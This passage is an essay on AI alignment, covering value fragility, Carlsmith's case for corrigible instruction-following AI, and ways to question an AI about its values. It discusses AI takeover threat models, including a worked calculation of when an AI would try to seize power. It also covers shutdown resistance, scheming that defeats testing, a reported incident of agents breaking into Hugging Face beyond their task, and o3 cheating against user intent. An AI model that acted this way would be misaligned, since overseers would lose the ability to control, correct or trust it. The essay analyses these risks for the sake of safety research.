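The successes with principles are evidence that training can teach a model to handle more than close copies of its examples. A model that learned from giving advice went on to behave better when it had to act for itself. But the new situation mainly required a value the model had already learned. Human writing contains many condemnations of blackmail, and hardly anyone defends it as a way to keep a job. The model had to apply a familiar judgment in an unfamiliar setting, which is much easier than judging something nobody has ever had an opinion about.

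The failures are just as far from the cases in the theoretical arguments. Those arguments describe systems that maximize human happiness with technology nobody has invented. In the experiments, an agent ran past a coin, and researchers found the mistake by altering only a few levels. In most of these tests, researchers also chose the situation and included an opportunity to misbehave. None of the models searched through millions of plans for the one it rated highest.

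Such experiments use cases that are new to the model but familiar to people, because researchers need to know what people think before they can mark an answer wrong. The picture study therefore left out images that were too distorted for people to recognize. A life of 200 years under sedation is only slightly beyond what is familiar, because most people can judge it as soon as someone describes it, but the question of whether perfect memory makes a person healthier is well beyond it.

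Researchers could learn more from questions that were once new to people too. Before hospitals had modern ventilators, hardly anyone had to decide whether a person with a beating heart and a permanently inactive brain was alive. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed treating such a person as dead, and many countries' laws now do. Researchers could describe such a patient to a model trained only on text from before 1950 and ask whether the patient is alive. If the model's answer differed from the committee's, that would not prove that its concept of death was fundamentally unlike the human one, since people in 1950 might have disagreed with the committee too. The answer people eventually reached also depended partly on doctors' practical needs.

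## How exact an AI's concepts must be for safety

An AI that disagreed with the Harvard committee about brain death would do limited harm if it advised one hospital, but far more if it could reshape the world to fit its view. The best-known argument that an AI's values must match ours almost exactly is about an AI with that much power.

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (January 2009) that unless the future is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". He thought a good future need not look human, and he would welcome strange beings with pleasures he could not imagine. But he thought a future without human values would be dull, like a universe filled with paperclips.

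Value fragility is the claim that strongly optimizing slightly wrong values yields a nearly worthless world. Yudkowsky gives three examples of minds that each lack one part of human values. A mind that lacks boredom replays its single best experience until the end of time. A mind that wants the feelings of discovery and love, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, simulates those feelings for itself. A mind that values everything except conscious experience makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether this is possible. *Complexity of value* compares the problem to dialing a phone number, since getting nine of ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like your friend.

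Yudkowsky and Soares published a newer version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith treats the two versions as one argument with three premises:

1. Training produces AIs whose motives are not exactly right.
2. If an AI optimizes hard for such motives, the resulting world is almost worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could take over the world and optimize that hard.

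If all three are true, building a superintelligence with present methods would ruin nearly everything people care about.

The book gives a stronger version of the first premise, that training produces a tangle of strange drives. Soares had argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that trained minds come to care about things that merely accompany what training rewards. For example, evolution selected people for reproducing, but they ended up with complicated tastes, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying that today's methods are too crude to produce a near miss in which an AI values love and happiness but not music. Yudkowsky expects some of an AI's values to be roughly right in training but to have their maximum somewhere its builders never intended, as the disease grader does.

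Carlsmith finds the first premise plausible but doubts the comparison with evolution. Evolution could not make people want reproductive success as such, because they had no concept of it until recently, whereas language models learn what "honesty" means before developers shape their motives. He adds that anyone who counts an AI's bad behavior in new situations as evidence should count its good behavior too. A reader of his essay replied that, on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, good behavior from today's AIs was never much evidence about far more capable ones.

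*The Problem* supports the third premise by arguing that AI will not stop at human level, because computers that learn to do a task usually go on to do it much better than people. But that doesn't show that a single AI would end up in control. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a comment thread on the 2009 essay, one reader agreed that relentlessly optimizing an imprecise value would make the universe dull, but thought this could happen only if one agent gained an overwhelming advantage over all the others.

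### What "slightly wrong" means

Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of error. Leaving out boredom removes a whole value, which is a larger change than giving it slightly the wrong weight. Suppose a good future needs both novelty (N) and pleasure (P), and its true value is √(N × P). Several AIs each have 100 units of resources to divide between the two.

| What the AI maximizes | Novelty | Pleasure | True value |
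|---|---|---|---|
| N^0.5 × P^0.5, the true value | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| N^0.4 × P^0.6 | 40 | 60 | 49 |
| N^0.1 × P^0.9 | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| P alone | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.49N + 0.51P | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Lowering the weight on novelty from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the value by only 2%. Leaving novelty out eliminates all of it, as Yudkowsky says. The AI in the last row has nearly the right weights, but it also loses all the value because it treats pleasure as a substitute for novelty. In this example, an AI's weights can be fairly inaccurate without much loss if it includes every ingredient and understands that none can replace another.

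Yudkowsky and Soares rely on cases like the last row. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, an online supplement to their book, they say that extreme solutions tend to be best in many problems, not only in linear ones like the care home's. Carlsmith considers this insufficient and has yet to see anyone make a rigorous case for fragility. He also points out that not every set of values is fragile. For instance, someone who mainly wants the future to be free of suffering could accept a universe of paperclips.

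### An AI that follows instructions

Carlsmith still accepts the second premise for AIs that pursue long-term goals without limit, and he thinks present methods probably can't make their values exact enough. In November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, he argued that developers should not try to build such an AI. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for one whose values are so good that people could safely let it run everything without being able to stop it. Carlsmith notes that, by the usual arguments, even a perfect sovereign would take over the world, because power helps with almost any long-term goal, including good ones.

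Carlsmith would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. Yudkowsky calls an AI corrigible if it doesn't want exactly what we want but still doesn't take over. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a corrigible AI is the better near-term aim, but they expect attempts to build one to fail. They therefore disagree with Carlsmith mostly about how hard corrigibility is to achieve.

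The book argues that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that is never satisfied, so it will always gain from more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI only some reason to take over, which other motives could outweigh. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 10 points and a failed one at −10, and its aversion to trying subtracts 5 points either way. If the chance of success is 20%, trying is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 − 5 = −11 points, so the AI doesn't try. If the chance is 99%, trying is worth 4.8 points, so the AI tries.

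The AI's motives are the same in both cases, so its safety depends on what it can do. Carlsmith therefore also wants developers to limit an AI's opportunities, and is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make more capable ones safe.

### Judging actions and judging outcomes

An AI can judge a choice by its outcome or by the kind of action it is. Suppose one lie today would save an AI from telling five next week. An AI that minimizes the number of lies it tells will lie today, but an AI that refuses to lie will not.

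Carlsmith wants AIs to follow instructions in this second way. Such an AI shuts down when told to, even though this means it can't follow any more instructions. An AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible would have a reason to stay on.

An AI that judges actions can still work toward distant results. If it were told to make a company profitable over ten years, it would make long-term plans as part of following the instruction, but it would not want the profit for its own sake.

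Some theorists doubt that a very capable agent would keep judging actions in this way, because an agent that does so doesn't pursue one consistent goal over time, and others could exploit that. Carlsmith answers that such an agent can still rank its options consistently at any given moment, and that it may lose little by changing goals over time.

He hopes that rules about actions can work as filters. An honest person rules out lies and chooses among the remaining sentences for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest sentence possible. He compares this to recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, which he expects to be easier than creating the most catlike image possible, because creating that image means optimizing for the concept itself. Image classifiers can be reliable enough on ordinary new pictures, even though they make odd mistakes on specially altered ones.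 He suspects that recognizing which options fit an instruction is similar.

To show how much error this allows, he imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If an AI that cared about honesty would be safe, this one will be too, unless it meets a case where the difference leads to something dangerous. People also differ slightly about what counts as honest, and we don't usually distrust them for it.

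Suppose the AI with the disease grader in the sedation clinic also follows a rule never to treat anyone without consent. It still rates 200 years of sedation above the runner's life, so it offers people sedation. They refuse, and it goes back to curing pneumonia. Its concept of health is as wrong as before, but the error does little harm.

### Whether "harm" and "instruction" diverge too

The comparison with photographs is imperfect because an image classifier doesn't usually choose which photographs it sees, while an AI that plans chooses among options it has searched for. A wide enough search can still find the harmful plans that a filter misses. If harmful plans score highest and the filter catches 99.9% of them, the AI can compare about a thousand times as many plans before it is as likely to choose a harmful one as it was without the filter.

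Carlsmith accepts that a slightly wrong rule is dangerous when it has to restrain a separate, powerful drive. He is more hopeful about an AI that pursues results only because it was instructed to. If its concept of an instruction breaks down in a strange case, it may stop pursuing results and become useless instead of dangerous. That could happen, but the AI might also keep pursuing the ten-year profit and stop following the limits that came with it.

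How reliably an AI can follow a safety rule depends largely on the rule's wording. "Do not copy yourself to another computer" describes an act that people and AIs can identify in nearly every case. "Do no harm" is much less exact, because whether sedation harms someone depends on what health is. An AI with the disease grader could follow that rule and still fill the clinic, and it might consider waking the patients harmful. A rule against harm can therefore fail in the same extreme cases as the AI's concept of health.

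"Consent" and "instruction" lie in between. An AI eager to sedate people could look for a description of the clinic that would get them to agree. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) describes a hypothetical helpful and harmless language model that reconsiders what those words require. It might decide that being helpful means following suggestions from earlier text in its context, which would change who gives it instructions. Or it might decide that being harmless means forcing people to be safe. That would turn a limit on its own actions into an outcome to pursue, and its concept of safety would then have to be almost exactly right.

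Carlsmith says he has not seen an argument that corrigibility is fragile, meaning that a small change in an AI's criteria would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power even if its behavior in training stayed the same. The examples here show how such a change might do that, but not that it probably would. Carlsmith also says that an AI that could destroy the world has to be far more reliable than an image classifier, so it is not much comfort that corrigibility might tolerate small errors.

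### The difficulties Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith considers the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem one of the two biggest for corrigibility. It would arise even for an AI with perfectly human ideals of virtue, because if there are enough ways to take over the world, some may break no rule.

The other big problem is how much weight to give a rule. If a rule has too little weight, an AI will break it when enough is at stake. But almost any sentence has some chance of being misleading, so an AI that put avoiding lies above everything else might focus excessively on reducing that chance, or say nothing at all. Carlsmith prefers a limited weight, which developers would have to get roughly right.

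A rule can also stop working when an AI changes how it understands the world. An AI with a rule against lying might think of a lie as a false sentence. If AIs later communicate by exchanging long lists of numbers, the rule may not cover deceiving one another that way. Developers also need to ensure that an AI doesn't build another AI that lacks the same rules.

The hardest step may be moving from tests to real use. Developers can safely test an AI only where it can't do serious harm, but they must then trust it where it can. If the AI is scheming, its good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Even if it isn't scheming, strange motives make its behavior in new situations harder to predict. To reduce the risk, Carlsmith would make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, test it at its new level, and then give it more freedom.

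Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that for a superintelligence "practically every choice becomes extreme", because it will have options no person or AI has had before. Similarly, almost everything we eat today would have been extreme to our distant ancestors. Carlsmith thinks this could happen but doesn't have to, because developers may be able to keep training AIs on the tasks they actually perform.

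One reader objected that an AI's rules and goals conflict. The reader argued that an AI trained to finish a task would see the operator's power to stop it as an obstacle, and that its rules would restrain it only superficially. The reader would instead make keeping the operator in control the AI's main goal, so that it has no separate goal for rules to restrain. This seems a better design if developers can achieve it, but the AI would then be optimizing for its concept of "in control", which would need to be more exact than if the AI used it only to filter out unacceptable actions.

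The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the problem of weight, since many of the agents took part even though they knew it was outside their task. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that no AI had yet gone rogue in a worrying way in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. The break-in doesn't appear to be an exception, but it shows that an AI can break important rules without such a goal.

Carlsmith himself calls it extremely scary to rely on superintelligent AIs with alien motives, even if they follow instructions. He wants people to use earlier AIs to find an alternative.

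### Whether people's values are fragile too

The argument for fragility includes no minimum difference between two sets of values, so it may apply to two people as well as to a person and an AI. Carlsmith explores this in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Some of his friends would be content with a future of experience machines, or of one perfect moment repeated forever, though Yudkowsky considers such futures worthless. Even two people who want only to maximize pleasure might disagree slightly about which pleasure is best, and each might then see the other's ideal universe as full of the wrong pleasure.

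If every small difference mattered this much, nobody could trust anyone else with the future. A person could not even trust herself after a book or a love affair had changed her a little. Carlsmith says Yudkowsky doesn't believe this, but that his assumptions lead toward it unless something limits them.

The argument would be weaker if people would come to agree after thinking long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Small differences may also matter less than the argument suggests. In the earlier example, if one person gives novelty a weight of 0.4 and another gives it 0.5, each would get 98% of the possible value from the other's ideal world. But a person who gives novelty no weight would create a world that is worthless to both of the others. Carlsmith's friends suggest that some people do leave out an ingredient that others consider essential.

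If people can tolerate some differences in one another's values, they may be able to tolerate some in an AI's. But AIs differ from people far more than people differ from each other, so the comparison is only modestly encouraging.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his 2025 review of the book. He argues that if we can't predict what a mind will want after training or selection changes it, we can't predict what our descendants will want either, so the book's argument proves too much. One of the book's authors replied in the comments that people who enjoy life can deliberately raise others who do. An engineer can likewise change an engine's blueprint without ruining the engine, although random changes will ruin it. Parents and schools do pass on values deliberately, but nobody directs cultural change as a whole, so the reply answers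 only part of Hanson's objection.

If fragility does hold between people, making an AI obey its owner perfectly is not enough, because one person who used such an AI to optimize the whole world could ruin it for almost everyone else. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) addresses the broader question of whether humanity would easily reach a nearly ideal future if it survived.

One response is to divide power. Suppose two people have completely different values, and each gets value in proportion to the resources she controls. If they split the resources equally, each gets half the value she would get from controlling everything, instead of all or none of it. But this helps only people who receive a share. Carlsmith has not yet seen a strong reason to think a balance of power among others would protect someone whose values none of them hold.

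### Questioning an honest system

People could look for dangerous differences by asking an honest AI about extreme cases. Suppose a hospital official describes the sedation clinic to the AI with the disease grader and asks, "Would you count this as health?" The AI says yes and scores each year 8.0 out of 10. The official would score it 2.0, so one question reveals the disagreement.

If she knows the AI's score is a weighted average of freedom from disease (F) and ability to act (A), she can also work out the cause. With F at 10 and A at 0, a score of 8.0 means the weights are 0.8 on F and 0.2 on A. She swaps the weights, and the AI now gives the sedated person 2.0.

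But suppose the AI measures a person's ability to act by the share of the things she wants to do that she can do. This works for ordinary patients, who want to work, go for walks and see friends. The AI then finds a treatment that removes every desire except the wish to lie still. A patient who has had it can do everything she wants, so F and A are both 10.

| Case | AI's score before the correction | AI's score after it | Official's score |
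|---|---|---|---|
| Runner with no complaints | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Sedated person | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Person who wants only to lie still | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |

The official never asked about the third case, and fixing the second may have convinced her that she didn't need to look further. She would do better to ask the AI which lives it rates highest, and which of those ratings she would be most likely to dispute. The AI could then search for revealing cases itself, and if it understands people well, it might mention the treatment immediately.

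This works only if the AI knows its own standard. Carlsmith notes that people don't always know what would taste best to them. He says that a current model asked for the most catlike image possible produces a reasonable picture of a cat, but searching a network directly for that image might find something else. In the podcast interview *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he is also wary of treating what a model has learned to say as strong evidence of how it will choose between plans. So an AI can answer sincerely and still be wrong about what it will do.

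In other cases, the official can't judge the answer. If the AI says that perfect memory would make a healthy woman healthier, she may have no firm opinion to compare it with. If it proposes a plan with 10,000 steps, she can judge only a summary. In the comments on the 2009 essay, one reader thought that even a future based on human values might horrify him. Another replied that the horror might not last, and that a human brain can't judge an entire future. If that is right, neither the official's objection nor her approval proves whether the AI is right.

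An honest answer can also become outdated. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes an AI agent that keeps checking why it is doing each part of a task, and eventually asks why it follows users' instructions at all. If it can remember its conclusion, the conclusion could affect everything it does later. The AI might truthfully say on Monday that it would never sedate anyone without consent, but understand consent differently by Friday. The essay found only one study that came close to testing this, and that study did not directly examine reasoning about goals. The official could repeat her questions whenever the AI has learned a great deal, but she would detect changes only in the cases on her list.

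Instead of asking about health, she could ask whether the AI would ever give people a treatment they had not agreed to after hearing a plain description of it. If the AI truthfully says no and doesn't change its mind, that answer covers the clinic, the treatment that removes desires, and many other cases nobody has thought of. The AI's concepts of consent and of a plain description still need to be good enough, but its concept of health can be quite wrong. She would also have to check whether it follows the rule when it has a chance to break it, because OpenAI's o3 could say that its plan went against the user's intentions and still cheat.
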